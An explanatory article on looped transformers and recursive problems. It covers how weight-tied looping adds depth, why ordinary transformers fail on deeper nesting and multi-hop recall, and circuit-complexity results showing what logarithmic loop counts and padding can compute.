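# Looped transformers and recursive problems

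## What is a looped transformer, and what is a recursive problem?

A looped transformer is a neural network that applies the same stack of layers several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next. It is also called a recurrent-depth or weight-tied transformer. An ordinary transformer applies a stack of different layers once. Looping lets the network compute for longer without adding weights, the learned numbers that a model stores. Much of the interest in looped transformers comes from recursive problems, in which each step needs the result of the step before. One example is evaluating a bracketed formula, where the inner operation has to be worked out before the outer one. Another is a chain of lookups, such as naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", which requires finding the performer first.

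### The ordinary transformer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, introduces the transformer as the usual architecture for large language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector, or list, of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model usually adds information about the token's position in the sequence.

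The vectors then pass through the layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention comes first. For every position it computes how relevant the other positions are (in most language models, only the earlier ones) and adds a weighted mix of their vectors to the vector at that position. This is the only place where information moves from one token to another. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Xu and Sato (2025), in *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers*, write the whole layer in two lines, leaving out a rescaling step called normalization:

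X′ = X + Attn(X)

TF(X) = X′ + FF(X′)

Both parts add their results to the existing vectors, so a layer revises the vectors rather than replacing them. The vectors at each point, one per token, are called the hidden state. After the last layer, an output layer converts the hidden state into a prediction, typically a probability for each possible next token.

Within a layer, the hardware can process all positions at the same time, which is a large part of why transformers train quickly. But the layers must run in order, so a model with 32 layers gets 32 rounds of sequential work for each token it produces, whether the question is trivial or very hard. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a transformer as doing a vast amount of computation in parallel and only a limited amount in series. The survey *Barriers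 to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) lists the constant number of layers among the main obstacles to tasks with many dependent steps, and notes that letting the number of layers grow with the input would remove this obstacle in principle.

### The looping equation

Looping is one way to let it grow. Write B for a block of layers, h(0) for the embeddings of the input and h(t) for the hidden state after t loops. Then

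h(t+1) = B(h(t)), for t = 0, 1, …, T−1

where T is the loop count. The output layer reads h(T). Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, train this plain version with a block of four layers and up to eight loops. Its effective depth is the number of layers in the block multiplied by the loop count, so 4 × 8 = 32. The vectors go through 32 layers of work, and the model stores four layers of weights.

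Looping saves memory, but eight loops of four layers take about as much arithmetic as 32 separate layers, so a looped model is not correspondingly faster. The number of loops, T, can also be changed without retraining. The same weights can run for 16 loops, giving an effective depth of 64, although whether the extra loops help depends on what the block learned.

Looping changes a model's depth but not its number of weights, so a fair test compares the looped model with two ordinary models, one with equal weights and one with equal computation. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) makes both comparisons. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer applied once got 0.0% right and twelve separate layers got 100%. A single layer looped twelve times got 99.6%, with a twelfth of the weights of the twelve-layer model. Adding a column of numbers evidently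 depends much more on depth than on the number of weights.

Many designs loop only part of the network. Their effective depth is the number of layers that run once plus the number of looped layers times the loop count (*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, 2026). *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two arrangements that each store 28 layers and have an effective depth of 112, named after the language models that made them known. The Ouro style loops all 28 layers four times, for 28 × 4 = 112. The Huginn style runs eight layers once, loops a middle block of twelve layers eight times, and then runs another eight layers once, for 8 + 12 × 8 + 8 = 112.

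The plain equation has a weakness. The problem itself enters only through h(0), and every loop writes over the hidden state, so whatever the block fails to carry forward is gone. Many designs therefore supply the input again at every loop:

h(t+1) = B(h(t), e)

Here e stands for the original embeddings, or for the output of the layers before the loop. Supplying e at each loop is called input re-injection, or recall. A model can add e to the hidden state or append it as extra numbers, as *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes. Because e is present at each loop, the hidden state does not have to start from the input, and several models start it from zeros or random noise.

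### Recursion depth and length

The number of loops a problem needs depends more on its recursion depth than on its length. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) separates the two using Boolean expressions, which combine 1 (true) and 0 (false) with AND, OR and NOT. An expression's length is the number of operators in it. Its recursion depth is the number of levels in its tree, that is, the number of operators in the longest chain where each operator after the first needs the result of the previous one.

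Take a fairly flat expression:

((1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1)) AND ((0 OR 1) AND (1 OR 0))

It has seven operators, and no chain of them is longer than three. Now take a nested one:

NOT (0 OR (1 AND (NOT (1 AND 0))))

This has only five operators, but each of them sits inside the next, so its recursion depth is five. The longer problem is the shallower one. Suppose that each loop resolves every operator whose inputs are already known:

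| After loop | Flat expression | Nested expression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ((1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1)) AND ((0 OR 1) AND (1 OR 0)) | NOT (0 OR (1 AND (NOT (1 AND 0)))) |
| 1 | (0 OR 1) AND (1 AND 1) | NOT (0 OR (1 AND (NOT 0))) |
| 2 | 1 AND 1 | NOT (0 OR (1 AND 1)) |
| 3 | 1 | NOT (0 OR 1) |
| 4 | 1 | NOT 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

In the flat expression, four operators are ready at the start, and a transformer can evaluate them in parallel. In the nested expression, only one operator is ready at a time. The transformer can't get the answer from the outer levels alone, because changing the 0 in the innermost bracket to a 1 changes the final value from 0 to 1.

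Many nested expressions are easier to evaluate than they look. One of He's examples, in ordinary notation, is 1 OR (((NOT (1 AND 0)) AND 0) AND 1). It has five levels, but the outermost "1 OR" is enough to tell that the answer is 1. A second version replaces the first 1 with (1 OR 1). This adds an operator but leaves the recursion depth at five, because the new operator can run in parallel with the others. The pair shows that length can grow without recursion depth, but a correct answer to either expression is weak evidence that a model worked through five levels.

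The table is also an idealization. A hidden state contains vectors, and nothing in the architecture makes one loop correspond to one level. He assumes that each layer of an ordinary transformer can resolve one level. If the same were true of a looped transformer, a four-layer block would resolve four levels per loop, and eight loops would resolve 32.

Lookup chains fit the same scheme. Kohli and colleagues build theirs from invented facts that each link two entities by a relation. The model has to follow k relations in a row, so the recursion depth is k. Their prompts name one relation per step, so deeper questions are always longer. Boolean expressions are better for telling depth apart from length.

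Depth extrapolation means solving problems of greater recursion depth than any in training, such as chains of ten lookups after training on chains of up to five. This is harder than handling longer inputs, because a longer input may only add work that the model can do in parallel. An ordinary transformer can't add layers when the test problems get deeper, whereas a looped one can at least run more loops.

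### Fixed points

After the third loop the flat expression in the table is just 1, and further loops leave it alone. A hidden state that the block maps to itself is a fixed point, written h* with

h* = B(h*, e)

A block that reached the right answer and stayed there would be ideal for recursive problems, since nobody would need to know the depth in advance. As long as the model ran enough loops, extra ones would not change the answer. Re-injection matters here as well, because without e the equation for the fixed point does not depend on the problem. If the block then pulled every starting state to the same h*, the model would give the same answer to every question.

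Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that weight-tied networks often approach a fixed point, with each further layer contributing less than the one before. Not every such network does this. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, measured how far each layer of their weight-tied model moved the vectors and found that they were still moving after 24 layers, which they described as oscillation. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reported that many looped language models settle into constant cycles. In such a cycle, the state changes from layer to layer within the block but follows the same path in every loop, so it counts as a fixed point if one looks only at the end of each loop.

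### Looping over hidden states or over text

A model can also get more sequential steps by writing out a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that it produces as tokens and reads back before it answers. For the nested expression above, it might write that 1 AND 0 is 0, then that NOT 0 is 1, and so on outwards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, attribute the benefit to serial computation that a shallow transformer otherwise lacks. Each written token adds another pass through the whole stack of layers, because it comes out of the last layer and goes back in at the first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an ordinary transformer has no other route from later layers to earlier ones.

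Saunshi and colleagues observe that chain of thought is also a loop, one that produces a single token per pass. A looped transformer instead updates the vectors at all positions in each pass, and they call these intermediate results latent thoughts. A hidden state can hold far more information than a token, which is one choice from a vocabulary, but unlike a token it isn't in a language a person can read. *CoTFormer* (2023) points out that written tokens stay in the sequence, where later steps can use them directly, while a plain loop replaces the old hidden state with the new one. The pipeline that He proposes for deep nesting also loops over text, repeatedly finding a solvable part of an expression and replacing it with its value.

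### Origins

*Looped Actor* (2026) credits the first looped transformer to Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*. Transformers had overtaken recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a running state, on tasks such as translation. Yet they failed at things that recurrent networks did easily, such as copying a string longer than those in training. Dehghani and colleagues brought recurrence back by having their network revise all positions in parallel and repeat that revision. At each loop, the network also adds a code for the loop number, which the plain equation doesn't include. One version lets each position stop at a different time. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories, an ordinary transformer trained on each task separately with 10,000 examples had an average error of 15.2% and failed ten of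 the tasks. The Universal Transformer had an average error of 0.23% and failed none.

The next year Lan and colleagues also shared weights, but to save memory. Their model, ALBERT, is a variant of BERT, Google's text-encoding model. ALBERT-large has 24 layers, like BERT-large, but all of them use the same set of weights. Together with a smaller embedding table, this reduces the parameter count from 334 million to 18 million. The loop count is fixed. To clearly beat BERT-large, Lan and colleagues needed much wider layers and 235 million parameters, and that version processed its training data about three times more slowly than BERT-large.

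The deep equilibrium model of Bai and colleagues computes the state h* that the loop would converge to if it ran forever. It solves the equation h* = B(h*, e) with a numerical root-finder instead of running the loop step by step. Training then doesn't need to store the intermediate states, which cut memory use by up to 88% in their language-modelling experiments.

Interest picked up again in 2023. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou, Rajput and colleagues set a transformer's weights by hand so that it executes programs supplied in its input when run in a loop. All their constructions needed 13 layers or fewer. They warned that no one trains a language model in anything like this way. Later that year, *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) showed that training could produce useful loops on small tasks, such as fitting a line to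 examples in the prompt. Saunshi and colleagues then applied looping to language models with the depth and computation of an ordinary one-billion-parameter model. By July 2026, Huang and colleagues had sorted several dozen papers into an Ouro family and a Huginn family. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a review based on a literature search from October of that year, classifies the designs by architecture, training and inference.

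## Why do ordinary transformers fail on deeper nesting?

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it must fail once the nesting is deep enough. In experiments, though, small transformers tend to fail while they still have enough layers, because they have learned shortcuts that work only on problems like those in training. Language models that answer from memory also cannot use a fact stored in an early layer's weights if they need it for a second lookup after that layer has run.

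### Accuracy by depth and length

He trained a GPT-2-style transformer to evaluate Boolean expressions with at most five operators, then tested it on longer and deeper ones. The answer is always 0 or 1, so guessing gets about 50%. Accuracy came out as follows:

| Operators | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 | Depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 98% | – | – |
| 6 | 86% | 82% | 64% | – |
| 7 | 70% | 57% | 54% | 48% |
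| 8 | 66% | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| 9 | 67% | 59% | 61% | 56% |
| 10 | 80% | 62% | 54% | 51% |
| 11 | 67% | 68% | 58% | 54% |
| 12 | 74% | 66% | 53% | 53% |
| 13 | 70% | 56% | 58% | 52% |
| 14 | – | 68% | 59% | 53% |

Among expressions of the same length, deeper ones are nearly always harder. At depths four to six, accuracy drops at first as length grows, then fluctuates. The correlation between depth and accuracy at a fixed length averages −0.92, where −1 means that accuracy falls in a perfectly straight line. The correlation between length and accuracy at a fixed depth averages −0.21. He concludes that depth is a far greater challenge for transformers than length.

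The numbers support a weaker claim, that extra length hurts the model even at familiar depths and extra depth makes things worse. Each depth correlation rests on three or four points, and almost any steady decline over so few points gives a value near −1. The length correlations also understate an early drop. At depth four, accuracy falls from 100% to 70% as length rises from five to seven and then levels off, a pattern that a straight-line measure barely captures. Accuracy also falls within the range of training depths. Training included depth five, yet the model scores only 57% on expressions of depth five and length seven. No test could completely isolate depth with this training set, since an expression more than five levels deep must also have more than five operators.

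A lucky guess is less likely on He's arithmetic task because the answer is a three-digit number. A four-layer transformer trained on depths up to five had close to 0% accuracy on it by depth eight.

### The one-level-per-layer hypothesis

According to He, each layer can resolve only one level of nesting, because an intermediate result can't be used until the next layer. If so, the answers to more deeply nested expressions should appear in later layers, and models with more layers should handle more levels of nesting.

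To check the first, He applied the output layer to the hidden state after each of six layers, which gives a provisional score for the correct answer each time. On an expression of depth two, the score was already 0.78 after the second layer. On one of depth five, it was 0.33 after the fourth layer and 0.85 after the fifth. Adding an operator that can run in parallel, and so doesn't add depth, barely changed the scores.

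That is weak support. He shows only one expression for each case, and all of them have the form "1 OR (…)", which is true whatever the parentheses contain. The scores also jump between the fourth and fifth layers at depths three, four and five, instead of one layer later for each added level of nesting.

The second prediction fails. If each layer resolved one level, a four-layer model should struggle at depth five and an eight-layer model should manage depth eight. He compared models of these sizes on depths up to ten, and their accuracy never differed by more than 1%. A fixed number of layers must limit the depth a model can handle, but these models were not close enough to that limit for four more layers to matter. He takes the result as a sign that the models match surface patterns. That seems right, and it is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on the number of layers.

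### Learned shortcuts

An earlier experiment shows such a pattern most clearly. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on recursive functions and then worked out what procedure the models had learned. The models had two layers to read the input and two to write the output.

One function adds 1 to a binary number recursively, starting at the last digit. If that digit is 0, the function changes it to 1 and stops. If it is 1, the function changes it to 0 and adds 1 to the rest of the number. The recursion depth therefore grows with the number of consecutive 1s at the end. For example, 1011 ends in two 1s, so it becomes 1100 after two carries.

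The model learned a way to add 1 to a binary number without recursion. It located the 0 just before the final run of 1s, copied everything in front of that 0, wrote a 1 in its place, and filled the remaining places with 0s. For 1011, it copied the first 1, wrote a 1 and added two 0s, giving 1100. This method gives the right answer as long as the number contains a 0.

A number such as 111 has no 0s, and its successor, 1000, is one digit longer. These all-1s numbers are also the deepest cases at each length, and the model got every one of them wrong. Of all its errors, 91% were exactly one 0 short, such as 100 instead of 1000, as the reconstructed procedure predicts. The model relied on positions more than digits. When the researchers corrupted digits in its output as it was writing, it could still recover, but when they changed the code for a digit's position, it started its "1 followed by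 0s" routine in the wrong place.

The largest training set ran from 1 to 131,072, and only 17 of those numbers consist entirely of 1s in binary. A procedure that misses them is still almost perfect on the training data, so training didn't correct the error.

The order of the digits mattered too. In one test, the training numbers needed at most three levels of recursion. With the digits in their usual order and a low learning rate, the model fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell sharply on the test numbers. The same restriction did little harm when the digits were reversed. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the number of layers alone can't explain the failure on deeper cases.

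The second task was to list the contents of a tree. A preorder traversal lists each node before its branches, while an inorder traversal lists the left branch, then the node, then the right branch. For a tree with *a* at the top, *c* below it on the left and *t* on the right, preorder gives *a, c, t* and inorder gives *c, a, t*. The models managed preorder on trees with unfamiliar shapes but failed completely on inorder. The tree was already written in preorder in the input, so a model could skip the brackets and copy the letters. Inorder has no obvious shortcut, because the model must hold back each node until it has listed everything to its left.

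Models trained on a single step of the traversal did it well, so the difficulty was in combining steps. When they had to do two or three steps at once, they learned a separate trick for each number of steps.

*Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, extended the work to large language models. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had trouble finding a recursive rule from examples in the prompt. When they wrote the computation out step by step, they sometimes carried out a step wrongly and sometimes failed to stop. Those models are now several generations old. The more lasting finding is that one can construct a transformer that solves these tasks up to a bounded length, but training on inputs and outputs did not lead to it.

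### Facts in the wrong layer

Questions about facts raise a problem that Boolean expressions don't. To answer the earlier question about "Imagine", a model must identify John Lennon and then look up his spouse. Both facts are in its weights, but each layer has its own weights, and the hidden state at a given position passes through each layer only once. Suppose the first lookup finishes at layer 12, but the weights linking Lennon to Yoko Ono are in layer 8. By then the hidden state has already passed layer 8, so the model can answer only if a later layer also holds the fact. A looped model would return to layer 8 on its next pass.

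Biran, Gottesman and colleagues found signs of this in six language models with 32 to 80 layers (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024). They copied hidden states into a second prompt that makes the model describe the entity each state represents. The intermediate entity, such as Lennon, typically appeared in the early layers and the final answer in later ones. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate entity first appeared, on average, at layer 8.9 when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it could recall each fact separately but failed to combine them. This fits the idea that the first lookup finishes too late, although two of the six models showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

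The stronger evidence in "Hopping Too Late" comes from back-patching, which puts the hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and lets the model continue, in effect looping once through the layers in between. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the questions the model had got wrong, depending on the model and on which token was patched. But a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs. The figures therefore measure how often a useful second pass exists, and nobody would know in advance which one to run.

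In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, so they could control how each fact appeared in training. They used 95% of the facts to build two-step training questions. The other 5% appeared only on their own. After long training, the model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact was from the 95%, even when the first was not. If the second fact was from the 5%, accuracy stayed near chance.

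The proposed explanation is that the upper layers never learned to look such a fact up. In a one-step question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the first fact and the upper layers have to find the second. Two repairs support this explanation. Training only the upper layers on the neglected facts, presented as hidden states, improved accuracy substantially. The other repair made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, which is equivalent to looping a four-layer block twice. Accuracy then reached 97% when only the second fact came from the neglected group, and 84% when both did. With a Llama-style model, accuracy was only 54% when both did, so the repair is not always complete.

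Some models don't work through a chain in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps in *Layer-Order Inversion*. On four-step questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6. They did not see this inversion on two-step questions. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers pick among them. If so, a model can answer a four-step question correctly without doing four lookups one after another.

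### Answering without written steps

It is hard to measure how many steps a language model can take before it writes anything. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that a model may link the start of a question directly to its answer because the two appeared together in training, so they removed questions where this might have happened. Using invented facts also avoids the problem, but these may be unusually hard to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

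Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used real facts in unlikely combinations. One three-step question asks for the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. The model must answer at once. Guessing the most common answer gets under 5%. In some runs Greenblatt added filler, a count from 1 to 300 after the question:

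| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it and estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that this seriously inflated its scores. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores rise steeply from the older models to the newer ones.

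The depth of the chain matters here, as it did for Boolean expressions. Models did better at adding up several separately recalled numbers, which they can look up in parallel, than at following a chain with the same number of lookups. But depth can't fully explain the failures, since filler helps so much. Filler gives the model more positions to work at, but it doesn't lengthen the longest possible chain of sequential steps, because each position still passes through the same layers once.

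Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put a table of the relevant facts for each step into the prompt and repeated the material, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly and got more than 75% of the four-step ones. When it had to recall the facts from memory, it did worse than Opus 4. Matching entries in a table is easier than recalling them, but the result shows that the model has enough layers to follow a three-step chain.

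Smaller models can fail at two-step problems even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens and tested them before any fine-tuning. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, says that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gets 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers got about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Those with fewer parameters stayed within five points of guessing. All of the models could repeat a birth year stated directly in the prompt with at least 99% accuracy. Because the prompt supplied the facts, the way the weights store facts can't explain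 the failure, and 32 layers should be ample for two steps. Allen-Zhu concludes that ordinary pretraining text teaches this skill very slowly, and recommends adding simple two-step examples early in training.

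## What can looping compute that a fixed stack of layers cannot?

A looped transformer with a fixed loop count can compute only what an ordinary transformer can. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) treats it as an ordinary transformer whose layers share weights. Looping adds computational power only if the loop count grows with the length of the input. For many recursive problems, one extra loop each time the input doubles in length is enough.

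### TC0 and NC1

Theorists describe the limits of transformers by comparing them with Boolean circuits. A circuit passes bits through a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function such as AND or OR. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If all the gates at one level work at the same time, depth measures how long the circuit takes. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n.

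TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits have threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs, so a threshold gate can compute the majority of a million bits in one step.

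NC1 circuits also have polynomially many gates, but each gate has at most two inputs, and the depth may grow in proportion to log n. With two-input gates, an output needs at least log₂ n levels to depend on all n inputs, which is 10 for 1,024 bits and 20 for about a million. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Complexity theorists generally expect NC1 to contain problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

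Evaluating a Boolean formula is in NC1, however deeply the formula is nested. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that it is also NC1-complete, meaning that a very simple translation turns any other problem in NC1 into a formula to evaluate. TC0 circuits can carry out this translation, so if they could also evaluate every formula, they could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

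Fixed-depth transformers fall within TC0 because nothing inside a layer takes many sequential steps. A layer multiplies and adds numbers, and attention also needs exponentials and a division. A threshold circuit of constant depth can do all of this, including the weighted average over n positions, if each number has at most some fixed multiple of log n bits, which is about what it takes to give each position its own address. If one layer becomes a circuit of depth c, 32 layers become a circuit of depth 32c for any n. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a polynomial in n. The blog Computational Complexity (2025), by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, uses TC0 as a rough model of neural networks in general.

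If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate Boolean formulas of every size. This does not establish the size at which a particular model must fail. For any size limit, some transformer with enough layers can evaluate every formula within that limit.

### Composing 16 functions in four loops

A formula with n operators can be n levels deep, but an NC1 circuit evaluates it in a number of steps proportional to log n. A chain of functions shows how this is possible.

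Suppose a problem asks for the result of applying 16 functions in a row to a starting value x. The obvious method applies the first function to x, the next function to the result, and so on. If each loop applies one function, this takes 16 loops. But the functions can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order, so the model can combine neighbouring functions without knowing what value will reach them:

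| After loop | Functions left | Original functions in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 |

After four loops, only one function is left, and the output layer can look up its value at x. With 1,024 functions, pairing takes 10 loops instead of 1,024.

To combine two functions, the model needs to represent each one. A function on the numbers 1, 2 and 3 can be written as a list of its three outputs. Let f be [2, 3, 1], which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and let g be [1, 3, 2]. Applying f and then g sends 1 to 3, 2 to 2 and 3 to 1, so the combined function is [3, 2, 1].

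The same method works on the nested expression from earlier, NOT (0 OR (1 AND (NOT (1 AND 0)))). The expression applies five functions to the innermost 0, from the inside out: "1 AND", "NOT", "1 AND", "0 OR" and "NOT". Both "1 AND" and "0 OR" leave a bit unchanged, so we can call them KEEP.

| After loop | Functions left, from the inside out |
|---|---|
| 0 | KEEP, NOT, KEEP, KEEP, NOT |
| 1 | NOT, KEEP, NOT |
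| 2 | NOT, NOT |
| 3 | KEEP |

KEEP applied to 0 gives 0, the same answer the level-by-level method reached in five loops. A recursion depth of d therefore does not always require d loops. In this expression, each operator has at most one nested input. When both inputs are nested, regrouping is more complicated but can still be done in a logarithmic number of steps.

Pairing takes more storage than working through the chain in order, because the model has to store whole functions instead of just the current value. A function on k values is stored as a list of k entries, so the storage is trivial when the values are single bits but becomes a burden when they come from a large set.

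Saunshi and colleagues constructed a looped transformer with a single layer that composes n elements of any finite group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards, in log₂ n loops (rounded up). According to *Looped Transformers*, it uses constant precision and two attention heads, but its vectors grow in proportion to log n. For a group of g elements, the feed-forward network needs g² units, the number of entries in a table combining every pair of elements, plus a small extra term. For the five cards, the total is 14,442 units.

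Sometimes the model can spread the storage over the input. In p-hop induction, each token points to an earlier position in the text, and the model has to follow p pointers in a row. Saunshi and colleagues also have a one-layer construction for this task, which takes about log₂ p + 2 loops, or six loops for 16 hops. Its width is constant, but it needs a number of bits proportional to log n. It needs few loops because the number of hops covered can double from one loop to the next. Once every position stores where two hops lead, the model can read what is stored at that destination to find where four hops lead.

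This seems harder to do with facts stored in a model's weights. A question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" doesn't have a position for every song and musician. To combine "performer of" and "spouse of" in advance, a model would need something like a table covering all the songs it knows.

### Regular languages and graph connectivity

Merrill and Sabharwal use pairing to prove that a logarithmic number of loops is enough to recognize any regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize by reading one symbol at a time. For example, a machine needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", to recognize strings with an even number of 1s. Each symbol acts as a function from states to states. Reading a string composes these functions, so the transformer can combine them in pairs.

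Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer has an eight-layer block that runs log₂ n times, rounded up, for a string of n symbols, followed by nine layers that run once. A string of 1,000 symbols therefore takes 10 loops, or 89 layers in total. The same weights work for strings of every length, which was not true of an earlier construction by other researchers. Much of the block is used to determine, in each loop, which positions hold partial results that are ready to combine. This requires dividing small whole numbers, which Merrill and Sabharwal had to show a transformer can do. A fixed stack can have those positions built into each layer, so it needs only four more layers each time the string's length doubles, instead of eight.

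The theorem also covers ordinary transformers, whose layers have separate weights. For these, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognize any regular language on strings of up to n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. That gives a length of 64 symbols for 32 layers and 262,144 for 80 layers. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and a better construction might handle longer strings with the same number of layers.

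Pairing may not be worthwhile for short inputs. The looped construction needs 41 layers of work for 16 symbols and 57 for 64. A method that handled one symbol per layer would need fewer layers for inputs under 57 symbols.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers on a hard regular language, in which the model must track the combined effect of successive rearrangements of five objects. They recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of that distance took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the construction. On the fitted line, going from six layers to 24 extends the distance from about 23 tokens to about 310. Making six-layer models eight times wider, from 128 to 1,024, extends it only from about 9 to about 30. The fits use the best run for each model size, and the one for width rests on only four sizes, so the exact slopes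 are somewhat uncertain, but the gap between depth and width is large enough that the comparison still holds. Because these were ordinary transformers, the experiment doesn't show whether training a looped model produces the paired method.

Their other main theorem is about graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one vertex of a graph to another. This includes chains of lookups, where each fact is an edge. The construction again works by doubling. Let R_t(i, j) mean that some path of at most 2^t edges leads from vertex i to vertex j. Then

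R_{t+1}(i, j) is true if some vertex k has both R_t(i, k) and R_t(k, j).

Each loop joins two stretches of up to 2^t edges into one of up to 2^(t+1), so after log₂ n loops the model has covered every possible path in a graph with n vertices. The looped block has two layers, with 17 layers before it and one after. For a graph with 128 vertices, the model runs seven loops and applies 32 layers in total, counting repeats.

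However, the model must check every triple of i, k and j, and the construction adds a blank token to the input for each one. That is n³ extra tokens, or about two million for 128 vertices. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that 80 layers would be deep enough for 2.1 billion vertices, but the input would then need about 10²⁸ blank tokens, so on large graphs space limits this method long before depth does.

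*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler model that needs no blank tokens. Its attention has no softmax, the step that normally turns relevance scores into weights, and each loop multiplies three copies of the hidden state together. The distance covered therefore triples with each loop, reaching 3^L edges after L loops, so three loops are enough for a path of 16 edges. The model uses much wider vectors in place of the extra tokens, because each vertex's vector has one entry for every vertex in the graph.

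### Padding tokens

Blank tokens of this kind are called padding, and they have the same role as the filler in Greenblatt's tests. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, worked out exactly what padding and looping can do together, if the amount of padding grows no faster than a polynomial in n:

fixed depth + padding = TC0

(log n)^d loops + padding = TC^d, for d = 1, 2, 3, …

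TC^d is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with polynomially many gates and a depth proportional to (log n)^d. Earlier work had shown only that padded transformers of fixed depth can't solve problems outside TC^0. The new theorem shows that they can solve every problem in TC^0.

The proof uses padding tokens to store intermediate results. Suppose a transformer must decide whether any symbol occurs twice in a string of length n. With n² padding tokens, it can assign one token to each pair of positions, compare the symbols in every pair at once, and then use attention to check whether any pair matched. A condition that involves three positions at a time would need n³ tokens. More padding therefore lets the model handle conditions that involve more positions, while more loops let it handle longer chains of dependent steps.

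NC1 lies inside TC1, so with padding, a looped transformer can evaluate Boolean formulas of any size using a number of loops proportional to log n. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed stack of layers can do this. The same holds for recognizing context-free languages, which include the nested brackets of programming languages. Together, the classes TC^d for all values of d make up NC, the problems that can be solved quickly when a very large number of processors share the work.

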